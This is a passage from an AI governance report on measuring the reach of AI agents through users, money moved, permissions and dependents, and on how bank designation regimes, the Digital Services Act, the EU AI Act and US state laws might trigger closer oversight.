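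Zimmermann and colleagues also measure the reach of a maintainer, a person with the right to publish new versions of a package. They add up everything that one maintainer's account could affect, and find accounts that could affect hundreds of thousands of packages. Their data end in April 2018, so the numbers are out of date, but the method also applies to AI agents. If a deployer runs ten agents with modest reach under one administrator's password, counting each agent's clients separately may understate the risk.

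Firms don't publish an equivalent list of the AI agents they rely on. The purchasing agent's deployer knows which firms are its clients, but probably not which suppliers would run short of cash if those clients stopped paying, so a regulator would have to ask the clients.

The number of dependents is also a poor measure of reach without the time they would need to switch. In an outage, 1,000 clients that can each return to their old software in an hour lose about 42 client-days in total, whereas 50 clients that each need six months to hire and train new staff lose about 9,000. A deployer could measure switching time by turning the agent off for a few willing clients and timing how long they take to resume normal work. Public results from such tests of AI agents are hard to find.

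Substitutes need the same scepticism, because a rival agent may share the purchasing agent's underlying model and its flaws, or be unable to take on 5,000 new clients in a week. Bank regulators face a similar problem when they score banks partly on how easily others could replace their services.

### Three agents in four different orders

Three hypothetical agents show how much the measures can differ. The first is a companion app that only chats with people. It has 5 million users, 10,000 of whom would suffer serious distress if it closed. The second is a treasury agent that manages cash for 40 firms and moves $2 billion a day between their accounts, or $50 million per firm. The third is a code agent that one small team uses to maintain a software package used by 30,000 other projects. The agent can publish new versions of the package.

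| Measure | Companion app | Treasury agent | Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 million people | 40 firms | 1 team |
| Money moved per day | None | $2 billion | None |
| Strongest permission | None beyond replying | Spend | Write code that others run |
| Dependents | 10,000 people | 40 firms | 30,000 projects |

The companion app has the most users and the code agent the fewest. Measured by money, only the treasury agent has any significant reach. The code agent has the most dependents and, arguably, the broadest permissions. Its dangers are easy to underestimate because so few people use it. Zimmermann and colleagues describe how, in 2018, an attacker obtained a maintainer's login for a popular npm package and published a version that tried to send users' files to a remote server. A faulty or hijacked code agent could do the same to any of the 30,000 projects that installed its next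 update.

A regulator might prefer a single index, which could score each agent from 0 to 100 on each measure, with 100 for the highest of the three. Permissions need an arbitrary scale, such as 0 for replying, 75 for spending and 100 for writing code that others run. With that scale and equal weights, the code agent averages 50, the treasury agent 44 and the companion app 33. If the regulator doubles the weight on users, the companion app moves from last to first with 47, while the code agent falls to 40 and the treasury agent to 35. The order therefore depends on the choice of weights, which has no obvious right answer.

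An index also lets a low score on one measure offset a high score on another. If extra scrutiny began at a score of 60, none of the three systems would receive it under either set of weights, although each ranks first on at least one measure. The index also doesn't show which checks to apply. The companion app needs tests of how it treats vulnerable users, the treasury agent needs payment limits and daily account reconciliation, and the code agent needs independent review of each release.

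A separate trigger for each measure avoids these problems, since any one trigger would be enough to prompt closer oversight. Separate triggers would also flag more harmless systems, such as a popular spelling checker. This is tolerable if the first response is a short review and not a full audit. An index could still help a regulator decide which flagged systems to review first.

### Models that anyone can download

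All these measures assume that somebody can observe the system in use. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer then has no central point from which to see how people use, adapt or redistribute the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

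Download counts, the obvious substitute for usage data, are an unreliable measure of how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mostly on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The site counts a download whenever someone's software requests a model file. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated testing program may download the same small model every day. In February 2026, six small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series had about as many downloads as all the models of six competing organisations combined. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model use in January, even though Qwen was far ahead in downloads.

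Lambert and Brand argue that the various signals are strongly correlated and show the same trends. That makes downloads useful for following their main subject, the shift from American to Chinese models, but the correlation doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether a model has passed a million users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) improves on the public figures by using Hugging Face's internal records with duplicates removed, but it still counts downloads rather than people.

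Röttger and colleagues' scheme would recover part of the missing use. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers or staff would count as a provider and report its users, and only individuals who run a model for themselves would be exempt. But the regulator would first have to find the companies. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as monitoring modified versions that people share publicly, sharing incident reports, and watching for misuse of similar models that a provider hosts itself, but they concede that these do not close the gap. Because a developer can neither monitor nor recall an open-weight model, they recommend stricter capability triggers before release than for a hosted one, which means most of the scrutiny has to come before the model's reach is known.

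### People who never use the system

Röttger and colleagues had a good reason to leave out indirect exposure, but their rule also excludes people whom an agent seriously affects. For example, it leaves out a supplier whom the purchasing agent fails to pay and a job applicant whom a screening system rejects, because neither person sent the system any requests.

The figure would stay meaningful if it counted only the people or firms about whom the system makes a consequential decision, such as a payment, a loan or a rejection. Someone who scrolls past an AI-written advertisement would not be counted. The deployer's records should contain this number.

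Even then, the regulator may need to look at several agents at once. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give an example in which each of a bank's credit agents lowers applicants' scores when their credit records are short, because the estimate is less certain. Each agent passes its own check, which tests only whether it treats people with the same score alike. Yet the bank as a whole approves applicants with short records less often than equally creditworthy applicants with long ones. The regulator could count each agent's decisions to learn how many people the agents had judged, but it would need the combined approval rates to see the disparity.

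### Agents that create agents

If an agent can start other agents, its deployer can make the agent's reach look small by measuring each one separately. For example, if a purchasing agent divides its work among a hundred temporary agents, each may have only a modest budget when measured alone. To prevent this, an agent's reach should include everything that the agents it starts can do.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that a system can limit this total along a chain of delegation. Each resource has a number for the damage its misuse could cause, and each agent has a ceiling on the damage it may risk. When an agent delegates a task, the new agent may receive only permissions that the first one has, and its ceiling may be no higher than the first one's minus what the chain has already used. No agent can therefore reach more than the agent that delegated to it. For example, if the first agent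 has a budget of €10,000 and has spent €4,000, the next can spend at most €6,000.

The theorem covers only a single chain. If the first agent starts ten others in parallel, they must share one budget, or together they could spend €60,000. The guarantee also depends on the numbers someone assigned to the resources at the start, and on every agent going through the system that enforces the limits.

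Agents can also extend their reach by writing their own tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. People still published those servers, so Stein could count them. Stein acknowledges that counting public tools will no longer be useful if agents start building private ones as they need them.

### Systems used only by their developer

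User counts are least informative inside the companies that build the most advanced models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Such a system might have only 2,000 users, all of them employees, yet write the company's code, run its experiments and help train the model that will replace it.

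*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for AI systems that carry out AI research, several of which would also measure internal reach. The most direct is a permission list, which sets out the actions AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including none. For instance, a company could record whether an agent may start a large training run or change security settings by itself. Other metrics cover AI's role in high-stakes decisions and how the company divides its computing power among activities. A sharp rise in the computing power used to run models internally could mean that agents are doing more of the work.

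Some of this information is already public, but it rarely covers permissions. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but this doesn't measure how much of that code goes into use without a person reading it. They think companies could feasibly start on permission lists now, although someone would have to collect the entries from many teams and keep them up to date.

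Companies may be unwilling to publish such details, so the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. Combined figures would protect commercial secrets and show the general trend, but they would not help a regulator decide which company's system needed closer scrutiny. The four metrics the paper suggests as promising for governments to collect do not include permission lists. These lists would be the best place to begin for escalating oversight, because a change to an internal agent's access rights can greatly extend its reach in an afternoon without adding any users.

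## How financial regulators designate systemically important firms

Bank supervisors already apply stricter rules to banks as they grow. Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure would damage the world's financial system. These banks must hold more capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. The board set out the policy and named the first banks in November 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

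### Scoring a bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules on bank capital, designed the scoring method. A sample of large banks, roughly the 75 biggest in the world, report thirteen figures each year. For each figure, the committee works out what share of the sample's total each bank accounts for. It groups the thirteen shares into five categories and gives each category a fifth of the weight:

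score = 10,000 × (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-border activity) ÷ 5

Each term is the bank's share in that category, as a fraction. Multiplying by 10,000 turns the average into basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The bank in this table is invented.

| Category | Main figures | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 3.0% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued | 2.5% |
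| Substitutability | Payments made; assets held for clients; underwriting and trading | 1.5% |
| Complexity | Private derivatives contracts; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale | 3.0% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 2.0% |

The shares add up to 12%, so the average is 2.4% and the score is 240. The committee caps the substitutability share at 5%, because a few banks dominate payments and custody so heavily that this category could otherwise determine their scores.

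A bank with a score of 130 or more goes on the list and into one of five buckets. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019) sets each bucket's surcharge as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. The number of banks in each bucket comes from *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report on the November 2026 list by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

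| Bucket | Score | Capital surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The invented bank belongs in bucket 2, so if it has €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €6 billion of capital on top of the ordinary requirements. The empty top bucket is meant to discourage the largest bank from growing further. If a bank enters it, the committee will add a sixth bucket with a 4.5% surcharge, and so on.

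A bank that moves up a bucket has twelve months to raise the extra capital, while one that moves down can hold less immediately, unless its national authority delays the change. A bank that falls short of its requirement must agree a plan to rebuild its capital, and it faces limits on dividends until it has rebuilt it. The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before, but two of them changed buckets. Walker (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that the French bank's surcharge will rise to 2% and the Japanese bank's will fall to 1%. Of the scoring categories, complexity contributed most to this year's score changes.

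The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the page that publishes the scores, notes that bucket allocations include some supervisory judgement. But the process does not need an accusation or a vote to begin, because the figures come in every year.

Two features of the formula matter to anyone who wants to copy it. First, it estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do but not how likely the failure is, so it covers only the severity part of the earlier calculation of expected harm. Second, it measures shares instead of amounts. Since the shares in the sample add up to 100%, no more than 76 banks could ever score 130 or more, however large banking became.

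Triggers based on market share work fairly well for banks, whose business grows fairly slowly, but they would work badly for AI agents. If each of the purchasing agent's 5,000 clients pays out €60,000 a day, the agent moves €300 million a day. If all purchasing agents together move €1 billion a day, its share is 30%. If the market then grows to €10 billion and the agent's volume grows to €1 billion, its share drops to 10% even though it moves more than three times as much money. A trigger for agents should therefore use absolute amounts, or at least include a fixed amount above which it applies regardless of share.

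A global score can also miss a bank that is very important to one country. National authorities run separate schemes for those banks, and the committee gives them principles but no set formula. They may consider the size and concentration of the country's banking sector. An AI agent that handles benefit payments for one small state would need similar treatment.

### Designation case by case

The United States has a different procedure for large financial companies that are not banks. In 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer American International Group (AIG), which had sold vast amounts of protection against bond defaults. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had not kept that risk in check. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's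 *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) traces the Council to complaints that gaps between regulators had let the danger build up.

The Council can place a nonbank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must find that the company could threaten the country's financial stability, either through its financial distress or through the nature, size, concentration or connections of its activities. At first the Council screened companies with numerical thresholds, beginning at $50 billion of assets, but it always decided on each company individually.

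The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal district court overturned its designation for two reasons. The Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and assessed only the consequences. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The Council appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration. MetLife remains the last company it has designated, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

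Successive administrations have rewritten the guidance since then. Under the 2019 version, the Council had to weigh costs against benefits and estimate the likelihood of distress. The 2023 version removed the estimate of likelihood. In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose returning to the 2019 approach. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the proposed tests of cost and likelihood follow both the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling.

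The proposal, which the Council published in the Federal Register (2026), would make it harder to designate a company. A "threat to financial stability" would have to be capable of severely damaging the broader economy, whereas the test in the 2023 framework was whether events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The Council would first try to address a risky activity wherever it occurs, and would consider an individual company only if that failed. Before designating a company, the Council would also tell it what it could do to remove the threat.

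At its July meeting, the Council heard a presentation on the public comments and planned to keep working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the September meeting, records votes on the budget and the minutes.

Paul Atkins, who chairs the US securities regulator and sits on the Council, would go further. In a statement published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025), he called nonbank designation "misguided from the start" and warned that an activist council could use it to punish companies that did not share its agenda. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other campaign groups signed, objects that the proposal will make it harder to designate companies that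 pose a risk.

The record better supports the second complaint, at least as a description of how the power works in practice. The Council has designated no firms for twelve years, under both kinds of guidance. This suggests that a power may go unused for long periods when officials must choose to use it against a company able to fight them in court, though it doesn't prove that the Council missed a dangerous firm.

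A regulator of AI agents would find the likelihood test especially hard to meet. An insurer's chance of distress can be estimated from decades of accounts and claims, but nobody has comparable records for an agent that did not exist two years ago. A rule requiring such an estimate would therefore make new systems hardest to designate while they were still poorly understood. The MetLife dispute also lasted more than three years from designation to the end of the appeal, longer than the purchasing agent took to grow from a hobby into a business with thousands of clients.

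The proposal's preference for regulating activities has some merit, because a rule that applies to every agent above a low payment limit would cover a thousand small purchasing agents that would not appear on a list of important companies.

### How firms avoid the label

At a score of 230, the invented bank must hold €2 billion more capital than at 229, or half a percent of its risk-weighted assets. It can lower its score from 240 to 229 by cutting its share of complexity from 3% to 2.45% and changing nothing else. The committee's figures are mostly snapshots from the end of the financial year, so the cut needs to last only a few days.

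In a European Central Bank working paper, *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) compared banks' activity at year-end with their activity in other quarters. They found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their surcharges. The cuts were larger when a bank had more to gain from a lower score and when its balance sheet was easier to adjust. An ordinary seasonal lull would not easily explain this pattern, because it would affect banks regardless of how near they were to a threshold. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), economists at the Federal Reserve, found that US banks lowered their fourth-quarter scores mainly by reducing the face value of their derivatives contracts.

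In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed scoring banks on their averages over the year. If the invented bank scores 240 for eleven months and 229 for one, its average is 239 and it stays in bucket 2. Averaging would also work for AI agents. If a regulator measured a deployer's reach only on 31 December, the deployer could ask its clients to hold their payments until January, but it could hardly ask them to do so all year. The regulator would also need to record each agent's peak permissions, because an agent allowed to empty an account on only one day of the year can still do so that day.

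Some firms have shrunk permanently. GE Capital sold businesses until its assets had fallen by more than half, and in 2016 the Council withdrew the firm's designation. That same year, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its American retail business, which became an independent company, Brighthouse Financial. Neither example shows how much designation contributed, because General Electric's shareholders had other reasons to want a smaller finance arm, and MetLife went ahead with the separation after winning its court challenge to designation.

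Better evidence comes from comparing banks on the list with similar banks that are not. *The Impact of the Identification of GSIBs on their Business Model*, by Violon, Durant and Toader, does this for 97 large banks between 2005 and 2016. Listed banks slowed the growth of their balance sheets relative to the others and had more capital for each euro of assets. The study found no sign that they lent less to the wider economy.

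Supporters of the scheme can reply that it was meant to encourage such reductions. The Basel Committee writes that surcharges should give banks a reason "to reduce (or at least not increase) their systemic importance over time". On this view, GE Capital was a success because the extra supervision ended when the danger did. This argument is convincing when a firm really sheds business, but it doesn't justify a reduction that lasts only for the last week of the year.

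Splitting an insurer into two companies with separate investments and managers makes it less likely that the whole business will fail at once. But if the purchasing agent's deployer split into two companies with 2,500 clients each, and both kept using the same model and payment software, one flaw would still stop all 5,000 clients from paying. A regulator would therefore have to count the combined reach of systems that share essential components, whoever owns them.

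### Whether the label promises a bailout

Lenders charge less to a company that they expect the government to rescue. The company can then grow more cheaply and take larger risks, since taxpayers would bear some of the losses. Economists call this moral hazard. An official list of firms that are too important to fail might make it worse by showing lenders which companies the government is likely to rescue. The US Congress was aware of this danger and explicitly tasked the Council with ending expectations that the government would protect these companies' investors.

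In *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) studied how banks' share prices moved on the days when regulators announced parts of the new regime. News of stricter rules reduced the value of the affected banks. The official naming of the banks partly offset that loss, as one would expect if investors took the label as a sign of government support. The Financial Stability Board concluded in a wider review, completed in 2021, that measures of moral hazard had improved since the reforms but some gaps remained.

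Two failures in March 2023 suggest that designation has less effect on whether governments rescue a firm than critics assume. Credit Suisse was on the list, and the Swiss government supported its sale to UBS with a guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list, but US authorities still protected all its depositors, including those with balances above the insured limit. Governments rescue firms when they fear the consequences of failure, whether or not those firms are listed. Designation may even make a rescue less likely, because it brings more capital and a plan for orderly failure.

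The same argument has begun over AI. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a government "backstop" for the company's spending on data centres. She soon withdrew the word, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company did not want government guarantees. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and if one failed, others would take its place. He was in effect claiming that AI companies would score low on the Basel Committee's substitutability measure, meaning that they are easy to replace. He may be right about the supply of models, but it is much less clear that thousands of businesses could move their agents, with their accounts and permissions, to another company in the week after a collapse.

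### Technology suppliers as critical firms

Financial regulators have since extended the approach from banks to the technology companies that banks rely on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how badly the supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its clients are, whether those clients use it for essential functions, and how hard it would be to replace; its size matters only through these factors.

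The authorities get much of their evidence from the suppliers' clients. Every bank, insurer and investment firm under the act must keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and give it to its supervisor. By combining the registers, the authorities can see how many firms depend on the same supplier. The purchasing agent's deployer would struggle to provide this kind of information about dependencies by itself. A supplier can also ask for designation, perhaps hoping that a supervisor's attention will reassure its customers.

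In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, of 19 suppliers. It included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, along with data companies such as Bloomberg, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the three authorities now leads the oversight of each supplier. That authority can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can fine a supplier that obstructs it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service.

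Under the UK's regime for critical third parties, whose rules took effect in January 2025, the Treasury designates suppliers after consulting the financial regulators. The regulators can then set rules for those suppliers directly, and require them to test their resilience and report serious incidents. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated no suppliers in the regime's first year, and urged it to designate by the end of 2026 the AI and cloud providers that finance most depends on.

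These regimes come closer to escalating oversight of AI than the bank list does, because they designate companies based on how much financial firms depend on them, even if those companies hold no deposits. But both protect the financial system, so 5,000 manufacturers relying on one AI purchasing agent would not count towards its designation. They also concentrate on whether a service is secure and keeps running, so a bank that reaches an AI model through a designated cloud company gains some protection against an outage but much less against a model that makes the same bad lending decision for every client.

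### Proposals to label AI companies

The committee's request is the most concrete proposal so far, since the committee asked ministers to use a power they already have. Two members of the US Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, made a similar request in 2019, when they asked the Council to consider designating Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as systemically important utilities for financial markets. The Council did not designate them.

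The Council would have even more trouble designating an AI developer. Its power over nonbanks covers only companies whose revenue or assets are at least 85% financial. A company that sells a general-purpose model to hospitals, law firms and banks will not meet that test, even if many banks could not operate without the model. According to the U.S. Treasury, the Council has dealt with AI through a working group and four roundtables with industry. Congress would need to pass a new law before the Council could designate an AI developer for its importance to the economy as a whole.

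Legislators drafting such a law would also have to decide what to designate. A bank is one legal group with one balance sheet, but the purchasing agent depends on a model developer, a deployer, a cloud host and a payment company, any of which could halt it. Designating the developer would cover every product built on the model, including low-risk ones such as recipe apps, while designating the deployer would miss a flaw that many deployers share. The European approach suggests a sensible compromise, in which the authority designates whichever supplier clients cannot replace and also looks at subcontractors.

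### Which categories fit an AI agent

Of the criteria for designating banks, substitutability applies best to AI agents. The Basel Committee estimates it from a bank's share of services such as payments, assuming that a rival would struggle to absorb a very large share quickly. For an agent, the time clients need to switch would measure substitutability more directly.

Interconnectedness also applies to AI agents, but it has to be measured differently. Banks are linked by debts in euros or dollars, which a supervisor can add up. An agent's links are rights to read, write and send instructions, and one right to change a shared payment file may matter more than a thousand rights to read a calendar. A graph of these links is therefore more informative than a total.

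A bank's total exposures combine most of what it could lose in one figure, but an agent's size needs separate measures for users and money, because one can be high while the other is low, as with the companion app and the treasury agent. Cross-border activity is relevant because a failure in several countries requires several authorities to cooperate. But any agent with a website can acquire foreign clients in its first week, so the category would hardly separate important agents from trivial ones. It would be more useful to ask whether an authority in each country could order the agent to stop, and whom that authority would contact.

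None of the committee's measures of complexity carry over to AI agents. Derivatives and hard-to-value assets make a failed bank slow to wind up because nobody can quickly establish who owes what. An agent with no assets can leave work that is similarly hard to untangle if it has delegated tasks to hundreds of other agents and kept poor logs. A regulator could test for this by picking a past transaction and timing how long the deployer takes to trace and reverse it.

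The bank score has no category for permissions because supervisors already know from a bank's licence what it may do. An agent's permissions can change in minutes, too quickly for a score that supervisors calculate once a year and a surcharge that banks have twelve months to meet. The surcharge is also a poor fit because capital covers losses after they occur. If the code agent published a corrupted update to the 30,000 projects that depend on it, extra capital would help its deployer compensate them but would not have stopped the release.

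## Laws that tie duties on AI services to users or revenue

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, requires the largest services to do more checking. The text published by the Council of the EU sets the threshold for this top tier at an average of 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more.

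A service that passes 45 million users takes on the extra duties only if the Commission designates it. The Commission usually bases this decision on a six-month average that the provider must publish. If the provider publishes nothing, the Commission can use other evidence, and the provider then has ten working days to respond. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its decision.

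A designated provider must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and users' mental well-being. The provider must then reduce the risks it finds, for instance by redesigning a feature or testing and changing an algorithm. It must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. Approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its global revenue.

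The provider must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Suppose a designated search service wants to let its assistant buy the products it finds. The service would have the same number of users, but it would gain permission to spend their money. If that could seriously affect consumers, the provider must assess how before it launches the feature.

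Of the duties in this section, this one comes closest to combining users and permissions in one trigger. But the provider is the first to judge whether a feature is critical. The listed risks also concern the public, so a fault that sent thousands of business payments to the wrong supplier might not count.

In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X, a designated service, over its recommender systems and its built-in chatbot, Grok, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Among other things, the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them.

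### Fourteen months from disclosure to duty

When the Commission designated the first services under the Digital Services Act in April 2023, an official said that systems like ChatGPT were more likely to come under future AI legislation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. OpenAI later built web search into ChatGPT, which made it look much more like the services the Act already covered. In October 2025 the company disclosed that this search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over six months (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*), more than two and a half times the threshold for designation.

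The Commission hoped to decide by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. It missed that target and designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August. By then ChatGPT's declared user count was 159.1 million, between Microsoft's Bing at 119 million and Google Search at 364 million.

The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) says the duties begin at the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives a deadline of four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The two dates agree if OpenAI was notified on the day of the announcement, because the four months would then end on 31 December 2026.

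The designation therefore came a little over ten months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the compliance period brings the total to a little over fourteen months. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT search averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to 30 September 2026. The service thus gained about 65 million EU users in a year, and that increase alone was well over the threshold, before any of the extra duties applied.

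Counting users did not cause the delay. Amazon published its own figure on 17 February 2023, and the Commission sent the company preliminary findings five days later, according to the judgment in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025). The Commission designated Amazon's store in its first batch on 25 April, 67 days after the disclosure. The EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge to the decision. A fixed number seems easier to defend in court than a finding about the dangers of one company, such as the finding the American council failed to defend against MetLife.

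### Whether the chat counts

The hard part with ChatGPT was deciding what kind of service it is. The Act's top tier covers only online platforms, which publish material from their users, and search engines, which let people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT works as a search engine when it looks something up on the web, but it doesn't clearly fit either category when it drafts a letter or discusses a divorce without consulting the web. The European Commission explained its decision in two sentences of its full press release, reasoning that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can respond to users.

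It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's hybrid service the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that search users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users, and that the decision does not appear to separate its functions. The Commission has limited earlier designations to one feature of a service. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and WhatsApp for Channels, its broadcasting feature. If the same pattern applied to ChatGPT, the duties would not cover ordinary chats.

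But providers must also assess risks that arise from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one. In its press release, the Commission says it can investigate any related system "where applicable", but it doesn't name any. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform* and propose classifying ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform.

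Under the narrow reading, when a distressed teenager asks ChatGPT for advice, OpenAI's duties might depend on whether the model consulted a website before replying, even if the advice was the same. That would be odd, so the related-systems argument is persuasive, at least where the same model writes answers with and without search. Until the Commission or a court adopts that argument, though, OpenAI can defend a risk assessment that concentrates on search. The published user figure counts only search users, so it can't be used to estimate what such an assessment leaves out.

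### The AI Act's second route

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the provider of a model, whichever services use it. The provider must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model normally comes under these duties by passing the compute threshold described earlier, above which it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

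The Commission can also designate a model below that level, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Its criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the AI Act, cover technical matters such as training data, autonomy and access to tools, and two measures of reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

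A model with 10,000 business users meets one criterion on a list, but the Commission still has to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold.

EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the classification rules in Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission can update the annex's criteria itself through secondary legislation. By early December 2026, it had announced no designations based on a model's reach.

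This may be because the best-known models pass the compute threshold anyway. The second route matters more for small, cheap models that companies use in large numbers for routine work. It could also matter for agents. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, mentions a model's users together with its autonomy and tools, and according to European Commission guidance, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a modest model because thousands of firms had connected it to their bank accounts.

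The purchasing agent's 5,000 client firms have registered with the deployer, and only the deployer has registered with the model's developer. The model could therefore have 5,000 business users or one, depending on who counts as its user. The Joint Research Centre's method avoids this ambiguity by requiring the deployer to report its users as well. If the Commission designated the model, the new duties would fall on the developer, which may know very little about how the agent pays invoices.

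### California and New York

Two American states base duties on both training compute and the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must publish a report with every new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. "Large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models.

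New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws could face federal lawsuits, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

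Revenue partly measures reach, because more customers usually mean more revenue. At $20 a month, about 2.1 million subscribers would bring in $500 million a year. But the threshold counts all of a developer's revenue and that of its affiliates. A car maker with revenue above the threshold would become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained a frontier model, even if nobody outside the company had used the model. A laboratory could give an equally powerful model to 100 million people and stay below the threshold if it earned little from it.

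Neither threshold would cover the purchasing agent's deployer, however much money the agent moved, because the company has never trained a frontier model. Nor would they cover the companies behind the three agents compared earlier, unless those companies also train frontier models. The companion app has 5 million users, a ninth of the EU's threshold, and the treasury and code agents have hardly any.

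### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for basing regulation on the company as a whole. They say training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities, partly because developers now get large improvements from letting models reason for longer. A compute threshold written into law may therefore soon cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The drawback of rules for particular uses is that they burden the many businesses that apply AI rather than the few that create the most capable systems.

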